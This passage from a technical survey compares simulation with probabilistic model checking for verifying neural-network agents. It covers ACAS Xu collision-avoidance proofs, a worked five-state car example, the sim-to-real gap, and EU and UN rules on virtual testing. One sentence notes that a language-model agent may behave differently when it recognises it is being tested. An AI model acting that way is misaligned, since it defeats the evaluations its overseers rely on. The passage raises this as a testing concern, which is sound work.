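Each network has six layers of 50 neurons and gives one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude determine which network is in use. The networks became a standard test for verification tools, and the 2026 competition still included them.

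Most of this work is open loop, meaning it checks single advisories. One property requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft, the intruder, is straight ahead and approaching. Another requires a strong right turn if the intruder approaches from the left. Researchers have also bounded how often a property fails, as *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) does for a rule against answering "clear of conflict" in certain situations.

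Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. A collision could still happen if the aircraft turns correctly but too slowly, or if the network reverses its advice a few seconds later. To rule out a collision, the proof has to include how the aircraft moves.

Julian and Kochenderfer did this for two open-source systems inspired by ACAS X, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They computed an over-approximation of every way an encounter could unfold and proved both systems safe within stated limits on how the aircraft can manoeuvre. The method can also allow for pilot delay and sensor error. For the turning system, they fixed the speeds of the two aircraft at 200 and 185 feet per second.

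### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove the original 45 networks safe over their full range of speeds. They made several assumptions in the system's favour:

- The sensors are perfect.
- The aircraft follows every advisory exactly and immediately.
- Both aircraft keep a constant speed.
- The intruder flies in a straight line.

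A system that is safe in reality should certainly be safe under these conditions.

The researchers rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks, so that they could run the networks on every possible input instead of reasoning about their layers. They then worked backwards from all possible near collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the positions where the network gives the advisory that leads to the collision, and repeated the step. If no earlier positions remain, the collision can't happen. If the search reaches a point where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres) apart and the system is not yet active, there is a complete path to a collision.

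The search usually found such a path within a minute. Rounding could have caused a false alarm, so Bak and Tran replayed the cases with the original networks, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, the system's own aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying one, it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network commanded a turn that took it back. In a third, the network switched from a left turn to a right turn shortly before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles describe the same direction but are very different inputs to the network.

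The proof succeeded only for a fast aircraft, flying between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The system with rounding is safe in this range, and checking the 3.7 million cases took about 32 minutes. Just below the range, at 964 feet per second, the original networks allow a collision. The proof doesn't cover the original networks even at high speed, so it applies only if the aircraft keeps the rounding step.

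An earlier study had found signs of the problem by random simulation. It simulated 1.5 million encounters, with sensor noise and realistic manoeuvres, and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1 in 10,000. But its results didn't show whether the noise or the networks caused the near collisions. Bak and Tran ran new simulations without noise, in 100 batches of 1.5 million. With both aircraft at the same altitude, there were about 17 collisions per batch on average, or one in 88,000 runs. With the aircraft at different altitudes, the average was 0.07 per batch, so about 93% of batches would contain none.

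Random simulation missed some of the aircraft speeds at which collisions can occur. The simulated collisions mostly involved a very slow aircraft and a very fast intruder. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no collision involved an aircraft faster than 452 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. An engineer who saw only the simulations might have concluded that a minimum speed of 500 feet per second would make the system safe.

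Bak and Tran also applied their method to the fixed speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. It took 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or at most about two hours of processor time, compared with 227 hours for the earlier method. However, the faster proof applies to networks with rounded inputs and assumes perfectly predictable aircraft, while the slower one applies to the networks without that rounding and allows for variation in how the aircraft turn.

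### A proof without a time limit

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found a way to establish closed-loop safety by checking individual decisions. Differential dynamic logic is used to prove statements about programs that control physical systems, with the physics written as differential equations.

The method starts with a control envelope, a rule for which actions are safe in which states. For a car following another car, for example, the envelope always allows full braking, but allows any other acceleration only when the car would still be able to avoid a crash. Someone proves in the logic that a car that obeys the envelope never hits the one in front, however long the trip. A verification tool then checks that the network's action obeys the envelope for every possible input in the safe region.

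The two proofs combine by induction. The car starts in a safe state, and every action the envelope allows leads to another safe state. If the network takes only those actions, the car stays safe forever. The ordinary open-loop properties of ACAS Xu don't guarantee safety in this way, because nobody has proved that obeying them keeps aircraft apart.

Teuber and colleagues tested the method on networks that advise climbs and descents, not on the 45 networks that advise turns. They assumed that the intruder flies level and left out "clear of conflict" advisories. The networks are safe when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", and each proof took about 20 minutes. They are unsafe after the other six advisories, and the tool listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples for each. In one case, the network advised descent for an aircraft that was supposed to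 climb, and a near collision followed six seconds later. If the intruder may climb or descend, even the two safe cases have counterexamples.

Unlike Bak and Tran's approach, this one gives a proof about the original network, without rounding or a time limit. But it needs a proven envelope to start from, which many tasks don't have.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a more cautious way to use such networks. A verification tool compares the network with the original table, one box of inputs at a time. Combining the network with parts of the table gives a system that provably agrees with the table everywhere. The combined system is therefore as safe as the table, but it also keeps any faults the table has.

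### How large the verified agents are

The largest network in Teuber and colleagues' tests had 270 ReLU neurons. Other tools have verified networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons, but for much weaker properties, such as that an image keeps its label if its pixels change slightly. Such a proof covers a tiny part of the possible inputs, whereas an agent has to act safely in every situation it can reach.

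The number of reachable states limits what COOL-MC can check, and the number of neurons hardly matters. In 2026, Gross and colleagues used COOL-MC to check policies for maintaining a network of bridges. The sepsis model from the same year is far smaller than the collision benchmarks that COOL-MC solved in 2022, and Gross points out that Storm could check it directly. COOL-MC's contribution was to attach readable medical labels to the numbered states, because an assessor could not write the properties without them.

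### Agents that people wrote by hand

Some agents contain no neural network. Programmers write these agents' beliefs, goals and rules for acting in languages designed for this purpose. A model checker can then examine the program that will run, and if a property fails, the programmer can look for the rule responsible and correct it. With a trained network, an engineer who finds a counterexample usually has to retrain the network and check everything again.

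Early checkers for such programs worked on a simplified version. A later checker, AJPF, executed the program itself, but needed nine hours for a property that another checker had verified in 65 seconds on a translated model. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) combines the two approaches for the vGOAL language. Its translator builds the model with the same decision-making code that runs the agent. Yang and Holvoet prove that the model and the program behave the same way, then pass the model to Storm or to NuSMV, a checker for models without probabilities.

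State explosion also affects hand-written agents. Yang and Holvoet tested three warehouse robots that carry workpieces between stations. With one delivery per robot, the model had 1,799 states and the check took under two minutes. With three deliveries each, it had 45,743 states and the check took over seven hours, mostly to build the model. A quicker procedure, which checks each robot alone and then every combination of single deliveries, took about 25 minutes. Any error it finds is real, but if it finds none, the full program may still contain errors that appear only over several deliveries.

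A proof about the program also relies on assumptions about the world that it doesn't verify. The programmer has to supply the probability that a robot fails to pick up a workpiece, just as the assessor of a trained agent has to supply the probability that braking fails.

### Mistakes that produce a false proof

Storm gives a result to many decimal places even when the model is wrong. In the example with the bend, raising the failure rate from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the goal probability from 0.952 to 0.886, so an agent that passed a requirement of 0.95 now fails it. The assessor can repeat the calculation over a range of plausible values and report where the verdict changes. A mismatch between the training simulator and the model used for checking is harder to spot. COOL-MC lets engineers train an agent in one simulator and check it on a separately written MDP, without assuming any formal relation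 between the two.

The agent may also have more information in the model than in use. A checker passes the exact state to the network, including the exact amount of fuel in the taxi. If the real taxi has only a rough gauge, the proof applies to an agent with better information than the real one. Gross and colleagues therefore let the assessor group fuel levels, for example 8, 9 and 10. The model then allows any action that the network would choose at any level in the group, and Storm computes the best and worst results. If the worst result still meets the requirement, the rough gauge is good enough.

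Some properties hold only because nothing in the model could violate them. If a typing error leaves every state without the label *crashed*, then every agent satisfies "never crashes". The taxi agent's probability of running out of fuel was zero, but this is evidence that it manages fuel well only if a different agent could have run out in the same model.

Before checking the agent, the assessor can quickly test the whole MDP by computing the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal and of reaching the hazard. If either is zero, no agent can reach that outcome in the model. The assessor can also check the deliberately bad agents used to test the condition. If Storm reports that a car driving straight at the nearest wall never crashes, the model or the labels are wrong.

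## One small agent checked both ways

A five-state example is small enough to solve by hand and quick to simulate, so we can directly compare the two kinds of result. In it, a car must drive through a narrow passage to reach its goal, but sometimes it slides onto the verge instead. The run ends when the car reaches *goal* or *crash*.

| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
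| start | drive | passage 0.9, verge 0.1 |
| start | stand still | start 1 |
| passage | keep going | goal 0.98, passage 0.01, crash 0.01 |
| verge | turn round | start 0.95, crash 0.05 |
| verge | reverse | start 1 |

The trained network always drives from *start* and always turns round on the verge. In the passage, only one action is available. The network's owner wants to know whether it reaches the goal with probability at least 0.98, whether it can ever crash, and whether a stricter requirement of 0.99 would be realistic.

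### The exact answers

The network's choices turn the model into a Markov chain, and three equations give the goal probability x from each state:

x(start) = 0.9 × x(passage) + 0.1 × x(verge)

x(passage) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.01 × x(passage) + 0.01 × 0

x(verge) = 0.95 × x(start) + 0.05 × 0

The equation for the passage gives x(passage) = 0.98/0.99, or about 0.9899. Substituting this and x(verge) into the equation for the start gives x(start) = 0.8909 + 0.095 × x(start), so x(start) = 0.8909/0.905, or about 0.9844. The agent meets the requirement of 0.98. The remaining 0.0156 is its crash probability, because the chance of moving back and forth between start and verge forever is zero.

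To find out whether 0.99 is realistic, the assessor looks for the best policy. Reversing on the verge always returns the car to the start, so the equation becomes x(start) = 0.9 × x(passage) + 0.1 × x(start), and x(start) equals x(passage), about 0.9899. No policy can do better, because every route to the goal leads through the passage. No agent on this road can therefore meet a requirement of 0.99, though the best policy falls short by only about 0.0001.

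This calculation also produces the policy that achieves the maximum. Hartmanns and Klauck (2022), in *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, explain that planning and AI methods aim to find a good strategy, while verification aims to calculate a probability and produces the strategy as a side effect. Here the engineers can learn from the strategy that the network should reverse on the verge. That change alone would cut the crash probability from 1.56% to 1.01%.

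The network makes the wrong choice in only one state. In an example from Chakraborty and colleagues, one wrong choice makes an otherwise perfect Frozen Lake policy perform badly. The car's mistake has a smaller effect because only one run in ten reaches the verge, and turning round there usually works.

### The evidence for a failure

The property "never crashes" fails because the car can crash in two steps. It can go from start to passage to crash, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or from start to verge to crash, with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Either run is a complete counterexample, but the more probable one is usually more useful to an engineer. *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (Han, Katoen and Damman, 2009) showed that finding it is a shortest-path problem. If the length of each transition is minus the logarithm of its probability, adding lengths corresponds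 to multiplying probabilities, so the shortest path to a crash is the most probable one. The run through the passage has length 4.71, and the run through the verge has length 5.30.

To refute the claim that the agent reaches the goal with probability at least 0.99, we need a set of crashing paths with a combined probability above 0.01. The two short crashes are enough, with a combined probability of 0.014. Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues (2014) note in *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* that finding such a set takes dedicated algorithms, whereas traditional model checking produces counterexamples as a by-product.

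These sets of paths can be hard to read. For the car that reverses on the verge, it takes four crashing paths to bring the total probability above 0.01, and two of them have a probability of only 0.00009 each. *Significant Diagnostic Counterexamples in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2008) proposes grouping paths that follow a similar pattern. The trained agent's crashes fall into two groups, those in the passage (1.00% of runs) and those on the verge (0.55%). This grouping helps an engineer decide what to fix, because better decisions on the verge would remove the second group, while any agent that sets out for the goal has to risk the passage.

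### The car that never moves

A policy that never moves has zero probability of crashing and zero probability of reaching the goal. Across all policies, the lowest crash probability is 0 and the highest goal probability is 0.9899, but no single policy achieves both.

The passage produces 98 arrivals for every crash, so no agent on this road can do better than that ratio. The trained agent manages about 63 arrivals per crash. An agent could instead toss a coin once, then either drive as well as possible or never move. Its crash probability would be 0.5%, about a third of the trained agent's, but its goal probability would be only 49.5%. Staying still in half of its runs lowers its crash probability but leaves the ratio at 98 arrivals per crash. Reporting the crash probability without the goal probability would make this agent look like an improvement.

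### The same agent in simulation

*Statistical Model Checking*, a page in the manual of the widely used model checker PRISM, explains how to apply both methods to one model. The tester chooses "Verify" for the exhaustive computation or "Simulate" for sampled runs, but must fix the agent's policy first. If the tester leaves a choice open, PRISM displays a warning and picks among the actions with equal probability. For this car, that would give a goal probability of about 0.987, higher than the trained agent's, because the simulated car would reverse on half its visits to the verge.

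When the network controls the agent, a run takes 2.2 steps on average. In 1,000 runs, the expected number of successes is 984. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval for that result is about 0.974 to 0.991 (the textbook formula gives 0.976 to 0.992). Because the interval contains 0.98, the tester can't say whether the agent meets the requirement, and PRISM returns no verdict in such a case.

A sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 15% chance of confirming that this agent meets the requirement. In roughly one sample in ten, fewer than 980 runs succeed, so the agent appears to fail a requirement that it actually meets.

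Suppose the tester instead makes 18,445 runs, the number Hoeffding's inequality requires for a margin of one percentage point. At the same success rate, the exact interval is about 0.983 to 0.986, so the requirement holds with 95% confidence. Hoeffding's margin would give an interval of 0.974 to 0.994, which still includes 0.98 and so leaves the result undecided. The tester should therefore choose which interval to use before seeing the data.

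PRISM also offers Wald's sequential test. If the tester accepts either verdict for goal probabilities between 0.978 and 0.982, the test needs about 3,300 runs on average for this agent, with a 5% chance of a wrong verdict in either direction.

The same simulation shows that the trained agent falls short of 0.99, since its whole interval lies below that, but it doesn't show that every agent would. Even a tester who already had the best policy would need about 3.7 million runs for a 50% chance of distinguishing 0.9899 from 0.99, and the result would apply only to that policy.

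The car that never moves causes a different problem, because its run never ends. PRISM stops each run after 10,000 steps by default and reports an error if it can't decide the property by then. Budde and colleagues explain that a simulator can detect such a trap statistically, but then has to store the states it has visited. It therefore loses one of simulation's main advantages, which is that it needs only a small, fixed amount of memory. A model checker simply returns a goal probability of zero.

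### What the two methods cost

With only five states, model checking takes less computation than simulation. It has to query the network in at most three states, whereas 18,445 runs take about 41,000 steps. Sampling can have the advantage on larger models. In *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic Model Checking*, Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues compared exhaustive and sampling methods on models of message queues and of a server that visits several stations in turn. With a memory limit of 700 megabytes, the exhaustive method could handle about 27 million states. Sampling never ran out of memory, even on far larger models.

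Outside the zone where either verdict was acceptable, squaring the permitted error probability, say from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, only doubled the number of runs.

Exhaustive computation needs almost no extra work to give a more precise answer. Solving the car's equations to ten decimal places takes no more effort than solving them to two, but estimating its goal probability to within 0.0001 by sampling takes about 5.9 million runs. Sampling was also not always faster for large time limits. In the queueing example, the exhaustive method finished early because the probabilities had stopped changing, while the sampled runs kept getting longer.

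### A wrong number in the passage

Both verdicts depend on the 0.01 crash probability in the passage. Suppose that on the real road the car crashes there with probability 0.02 and gets through with probability 0.97. The true probability of reaching the goal is then 0.9744, which is too low to meet the requirement. The model checker calculated 0.9844 and the simulation gave 0.983 to 0.986, so both methods wrongly passed the agent. More runs in the same simulator would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

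Retraining the agent wouldn't meet the requirement either, because with these numbers the highest achievable goal probability is 0.97/0.99, or about 0.9798, just below 0.98. The car can still crash and 0.99 is still unachievable, so the other two verdicts don't change.

The assessor can look for this weakness in advance by treating the crash probability as an unknown, c. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, survey methods for finding which values of such unknowns keep a property true. If the chance of staying in the passage remains 0.01, the goal probability is

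x(start) = (0.99 − c)/0.99 × 0.9/0.905

This is at least 0.98 as long as c is at most about 0.0144. If the network reversed on the verge, the limit on c would rise to 0.0198.

The assessor then has to check how accurate the estimate of c is. If the figure of 0.01 came from 10 crashes in 1,000 observed steps in the passage, its 95% interval is about 0.005 to 0.018. The verdict changes within that interval, so these observations are too few to support it, even though the calculation is exact.

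### The two results side by side

| | Simulation | Probabilistic model checking |
|---|---|---|
| Object examined | The agent, running in a simulator | A Markov chain built from the agent's actions and a formal model of its environment |
| Question answered | How often does this agent succeed under the sampled conditions? | What is this agent's goal probability in the model, and what is the best or worst that any policy could do? |
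| Coverage | The runs in the sample | Every run the model allows |
| Form of the result | An interval with a confidence level, here 0.983 to 0.986 at 95% | A number with at most a small numerical error, here 0.9844, or a guaranteed bound if the model is an over-approximation |
| What a pass means | A probability bound holds in the simulator, with the stated confidence; for "never", no violation turned up | The property holds in the model |
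| What a failure means | One bad run refutes "never" in the simulator; an interval wholly below the required probability refutes the bound, with the stated confidence | The model violates the property, and a path or a set of paths shows how |
| Cost | Many runs, especially for high precision or near the threshold; little memory | Memory and time that grow with the number of states and transitions; extra precision is cheap |
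| Assumption that can void it | The simulator matches the real setting, and the runs are independent draws from the conditions of use | The model's states and probabilities match the real setting, and the agent acts only on what the modelled state contains |

For a bound such as 0.98, the methods differ only in degree. A thousand runs were too few to show which side of the bound the goal probability was on, 18,445 runs settled it with 95% confidence, and more would further reduce the remaining doubt. Simulation would need an impractical number of runs only if the goal probability were extremely close to the bound.

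No number of crash-free runs can prove that the car never crashes. With the trained car, 191 runs have a 95% chance of including at least one crash. But if the car always reversed on the verge and crashed in the passage only once in a million steps, 1,000 runs would almost certainly contain no crash. The model checker would still find the same two-step counterexample, because it looks for any path to a crash with a probability above zero.

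Katoen (2007), in *Introduction*, the opening lecture of a course on model checking, describes a program in which three processes share a counter that should stay between 0 and 200. One adds to it, one subtracts from it if it is above zero, and one resets it to zero when it reaches 200. The checker found that the subtracting process can see that the counter is above zero when it is at 200, wait while another process resets it, and then subtract one, which makes the counter -1. A random test might take a long time to produce that order of events.

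Sampling one agent's runs also can't establish a claim about all policies. No number of runs of the trained car could show that 0.99 is unattainable. The model checker can show this because the model includes the actions the agent didn't take, including reversing on the verge.

Simulation has an advantage in principle too, because it needs only a program that runs. The agent can have a memory, and nobody has to write down the probability of each next state. Deep statistical model checking lacks part of this advantage because, as Mazouni and colleagues point out, it still requires a formal model of the task.

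Katz and colleagues compared three estimates of the probability of a near mid-air collision. The first came from exhaustive model checking of a lookup table, so it applied to the table rather than to the neural network. The second came from simulating the network, but it relied on a sample. The third came from an over-approximation of the network and was the only one that gave a guarantee about the network's performance, though that guarantee still depends on the model of how the aircraft move.

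Both methods depend on the model, as the passage showed. This dependence also makes a pass weaker than it looks and some failures doubtful. Merz, in *Model Checking*, illustrates this with the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which two parties on an insecure network use to convince each other of their identity. To keep the model small, he allowed only three participants, one run for each honest party, and an intruder who can store a single message. The checker found an attack in a fraction of a second, although the flaw had gone unnoticed for some 17 years before researchers first discovered it with model checking.

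After Merz repaired the protocol, the checker confirmed all three of his security properties. He doesn't count this as proof that the protocol is correct, since attacks that need several overlapping runs can't occur in his model. A counterexample can be a false alarm, but a reader can easily confirm the attack on the original protocol by following its messages one by one. When a property passes, there is no run to follow, so the assessor has to examine what the model left out.

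## Whether the result holds outside the simulator or the model

Making 18,445 simulated runs tests the agent in a program, while model checking solves equations for a file of states and probabilities. Either result applies to a real car only as far as the program or file resembles the road. The difference between behaviour in the simulator or model and behaviour in the real setting is called the sim-to-real gap. This gap can reverse a verdict, as one wrong crash probability did in the narrow passage. The assessor needs observations of the real system to find it.

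### Where the gap comes from

Part of the gap between simulation and reality comes from dynamics, the way things move and respond to forces. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) name inaccurate friction and contact physics as causes in robotics, along with sensing problems such as lighting and textures that look different to a real camera.

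Assessors can allow for uncertain dynamics by proving safety over a range of values. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, did this for a highway car with other cars ahead or behind in its lane. Their proof rules out collisions on trips of any length, even if the car's reaction time and braking force vary. When they applied it to the case study's neural network, they found inconsistencies between the written specification and the training simulator. Even after attempted fixes, many counterexamples pointed to problems in the simulator. A specification and a simulator can therefore describe the same car differently, even before either is compared with a real one.

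Simulated drivers and pilots behave as their programmers expected. Bak and Tran, for example, assumed an intruder aircraft that flies in a straight line at constant speed. Real drivers respond to the agent, and some will take advantage of a car that always gives way. An agent built on a language model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

The mix of situations can be wrong too, as in the earlier example of test drives with too few on icy roads.

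Formal models also tend to assume that the agent observes, decides and acts at exact intervals and without delay, but a busy processor can hold up any of these steps. A car that moves at 2.4 metres per second and takes ten readings a second covers 24 centimetres between readings. If it misses one, it covers 48 centimetres before the steering can respond.

### A real racing car

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to steer an F1/10, a small autonomous racing car, along a hallway and round a right-angled turn at up to 2.4 metres per second. A laser scanner on the car measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions, and the network turns these distances into a steering angle.

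The formal model describes the car by its position, speed and heading, and computes the length of each ray with trigonometry. The rays make verification hard. If a wall is 1 metre away, a ray that meets it at 15 degrees travels 3.86 metres, and one that meets it at 14 degrees travels 4.13 metres, so one degree of uncertainty about the car's heading becomes 27 centimetres of uncertainty in the network's input. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verification tool has to follow each possibility separately.

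The researchers tried to prove that the car never comes within 30 centimetres of a wall during a seven-second drive, which takes it round the turn and about halfway down the next hallway. The car could start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide. The tool, Verisig, divided the strip into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and computed an over-approximation of where the car could go from each piece. If a proof failed, the researchers tried smaller pieces.

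A full scan has 1,081 rays, far more than the tool could handle. With 21 rays, the tool verified 10 of 12 networks, and each piece of the strip took 1 to 6.5 hours on average. With 41 rays, it verified 98 of the 100 pieces for a small network, and the other two were still unfinished after 24 hours. It could not verify a larger network with 41 rays or either of the two networks with 61.

The researchers then drove the real car in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. Each of the 12 networks made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with none covered. When a ray bounces off a reflective surface and doesn't return, the scanner reports open space in that direction.

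| 21-ray networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| 7 verified with 0.5 cm pieces | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| 3 verified only with smaller pieces | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| 2 not verified | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

A verified network never touches a wall in the model, but on the real car the ten verified networks hit a wall in 10 of 100 runs, even with the surfaces covered. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour in that hallway. But the two unverified networks crashed in only 1 of 20 runs, so these results don't show that the verified networks were safer.

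In the unmodified hallway, the networks that were easiest to verify did best. This makes sense, because a network that needs smaller pieces is usually more sensitive to small changes in its input. But six of those seven networks came from a newer training algorithm and all the others came from an older one, so the training algorithm may explain the difference.

The scanner model was accurate for rays that returned, with over 90% of them within 5 centimetres of the prediction. It left out the rays that didn't return, and those caused the crashes. When the researchers removed five random rays near the turn in simulation, four of the networks drove safely in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car in the unmodified hallway, the same four had driven safely in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The simulator with missing rays therefore ranked the networks in roughly the same order as the real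 car did, but the researchers knew to add this fault only because the real car had crashed. They could not train a network that drove safely despite the missing rays.

### Measuring the gap

The most direct measurement uses paired runs, in which the assessor runs the agent in the real setting, recreates the same conditions in the simulator, and compares the outcomes. Badithela and colleagues did this with a robot arm that picks up objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph.

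A real run and its paired simulated run can end differently by chance, because some policies pick actions partly at random and a small difference in starting position can decide whether a grasp succeeds. The researchers therefore used the same random seed for both runs. They also averaged the results of 20 simulated runs from starting points within a two-centimetre square around the real one.

The average difference between real and simulated scores estimates the simulator's average error, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far off that estimate is likely to be. If scores lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1, so with 60 pairs of scores the true average difference is within 0.32 of the observed one with 90% confidence. Sharper methods give narrower bounds, but still only on the average, so the simulator could be far off in a rare situation.

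Assessors who have several policies can check whether the simulator ranks them correctly. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if the policies, plotted as points, lie on a rising straight line. A simulator that adds 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate has a perfect correlation. The best policy would still rank first, but an agent that fails a requirement such as P≥0.95 in reality could meet it in simulation.

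Researchers also report the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which measures how much the simulator's ranking mistakes matter. For each policy, the assessor finds the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it. The MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, and it is 0 when the simulator ranks them all correctly. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 30%, 50% and 60%, and the simulator swaps the last two. The differences are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, so the MMRV is about 0.067.

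### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

Paired runs can also correct the simulator's estimate. Let Y be the real score and f the simulated score for each of n pairs, and let g be the simulated score for each of N further runs. The estimate of real performance is

μ̂ = (1/N) × Σ gⱼ + (1/n) × Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ)

The first term is the simulated success rate, and the second is the average error measured on the pairs. If the paired and additional conditions are drawn at random from the same distribution, the estimate is correct on average, however poor the simulator is.

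Suppose 900 of 1,000 simulated runs succeed. In 50 pairs of real and simulated runs, 40 real runs and 44 simulated runs succeed, so the correction is (40 − 44)/50 = −0.08 and the estimate is 0.90 − 0.08 = 0.82. If the runs disagree in only four pairs, where the simulated run succeeded and the real one failed, the standard error is about 0.04. The 50 real runs alone would give a standard error of 0.057, and matching the combined estimate's precision would take about 100 real runs.

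A much worse simulator can produce the same totals. If eight pairs disagree in one direction and four in the other, the correction is still −0.08, but the standard error rises to 0.069, and the assessor would do better to ignore the simulator. Simulation helps only when the differences within pairs vary less than the real scores do.

Badithela and colleagues compared simulated and real robot trials. For a policy trained on one task, the correlation between paired real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 additional simulations, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. They calculated that adding the simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%.

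For a general-purpose policy tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20%. Without the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulation distinguished hard positions from easy ones but couldn't predict which objects would cause trouble within the easy ones.

Adding simulation runs eventually stops helping, because the error in the correction remains. In a test with up to 50,000 additional runs, the most efficient version of the method stopped improving within 5,000. The method's guarantee was approximate in these experiments, because the extra simulated objects came from public collections and only resembled the real ones.

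Choosing real trials well also reduces the number needed. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) studies how to pick the most informative camera viewpoints, table heights and object positions when limited to 100 real trials.

### Simulators learned from video

Building a physics simulator for every kitchen or workshop takes a lot of work, so researchers have begun to train simulators from video. Such a simulator, called a world model, is a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show next, given the robot's actions. A person or another network then judges whether the generated video shows success. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies. It reproduced the robot's arm movements well but had trouble with realistic contact between the arm and objects.

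*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports very close agreement between a world model's success rates and the real ones. Across six general-purpose policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions (540 evaluations in total), the correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. But the world model received the first image and the policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. In a closed loop, an error in one image can change the next action, and the errors can build up.

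In *PlayWorld* (2026), the correlation was 0.877, based on 20 real and 50 generated runs per policy. Some disagreement is expected with so few real runs. For example, if a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 runs, the 95% interval for its success rate is 27% to 73%.

World models often make tasks look too easy. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did so in a comparison of three policies on three tasks. Sometimes the generated video shows the robot completing a grasp that fails in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes additional training that reduces this problem. It cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points across 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. However, the error was measured against a physics simulator, so the result doesn't show how closely the model matches a real robot.

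A world model's settings can also change its results. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) tests three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models, which generate images in a series of refinement steps. With only two steps, some of the models ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of the real ranking. A random ranking of three policies is right one time in six, so a correct ranking in such a small study is weak evidence that the simulator is accurate.

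### What regulators ask of virtual tests

Manufacturers of automated vehicles want simulation to count as evidence when they apply for approval. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. They must also support their case with track tests and real-world trials, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

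UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after their adoption. They don't automatically allow driverless vehicles on public roads (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Guidance on applying them, including on the credibility of simulations, was still in draft in September, when a UN working party discussed a revised version (listed on GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations).

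The European Union has had detailed requirements since 2022. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) includes principles for assessing the credibility of virtual tests. The version in force on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the manufacturer to examine several kinds of uncertainty:

- For critical inputs, the manufacturer must use robust estimates, for example from repeated measurements.
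- For critical parameters without a single exact value, it must give a distribution or a confidence interval.
- For modelling assumptions, it must quantify the uncertainty they cause, where possible by comparing different modelling approaches.
- It must also aim to separate chance variation, which more data can't reduce, from lack of knowledge, which more data can.

The manufacturer records all this in a "simulation handbook" and maintains it as long as the simulation is in use. The approval authority may audit the documents or run physical tests.

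For the F1/10 car, repeated scans from a known position would have given good estimates of the scanner's ordinary errors. Comparing two models of the scanner, one of which loses rays near the turn, would have shown how strongly some networks depend on complete scans. But the engineers would have had to think of lost rays before building the second model.

The EU rules also require the manufacturer to report each year after approval on how the system performs on the road, and to show that this performance is consistent with the assessment made before the vehicle went on sale.

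The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 but left the credibility requirements unchanged. Fully automated vehicles had been limited to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The amendment prepares for unlimited numbers, starting with cars that park themselves at no more than 30 kilometres per hour.

### Why road testing can't replace simulation

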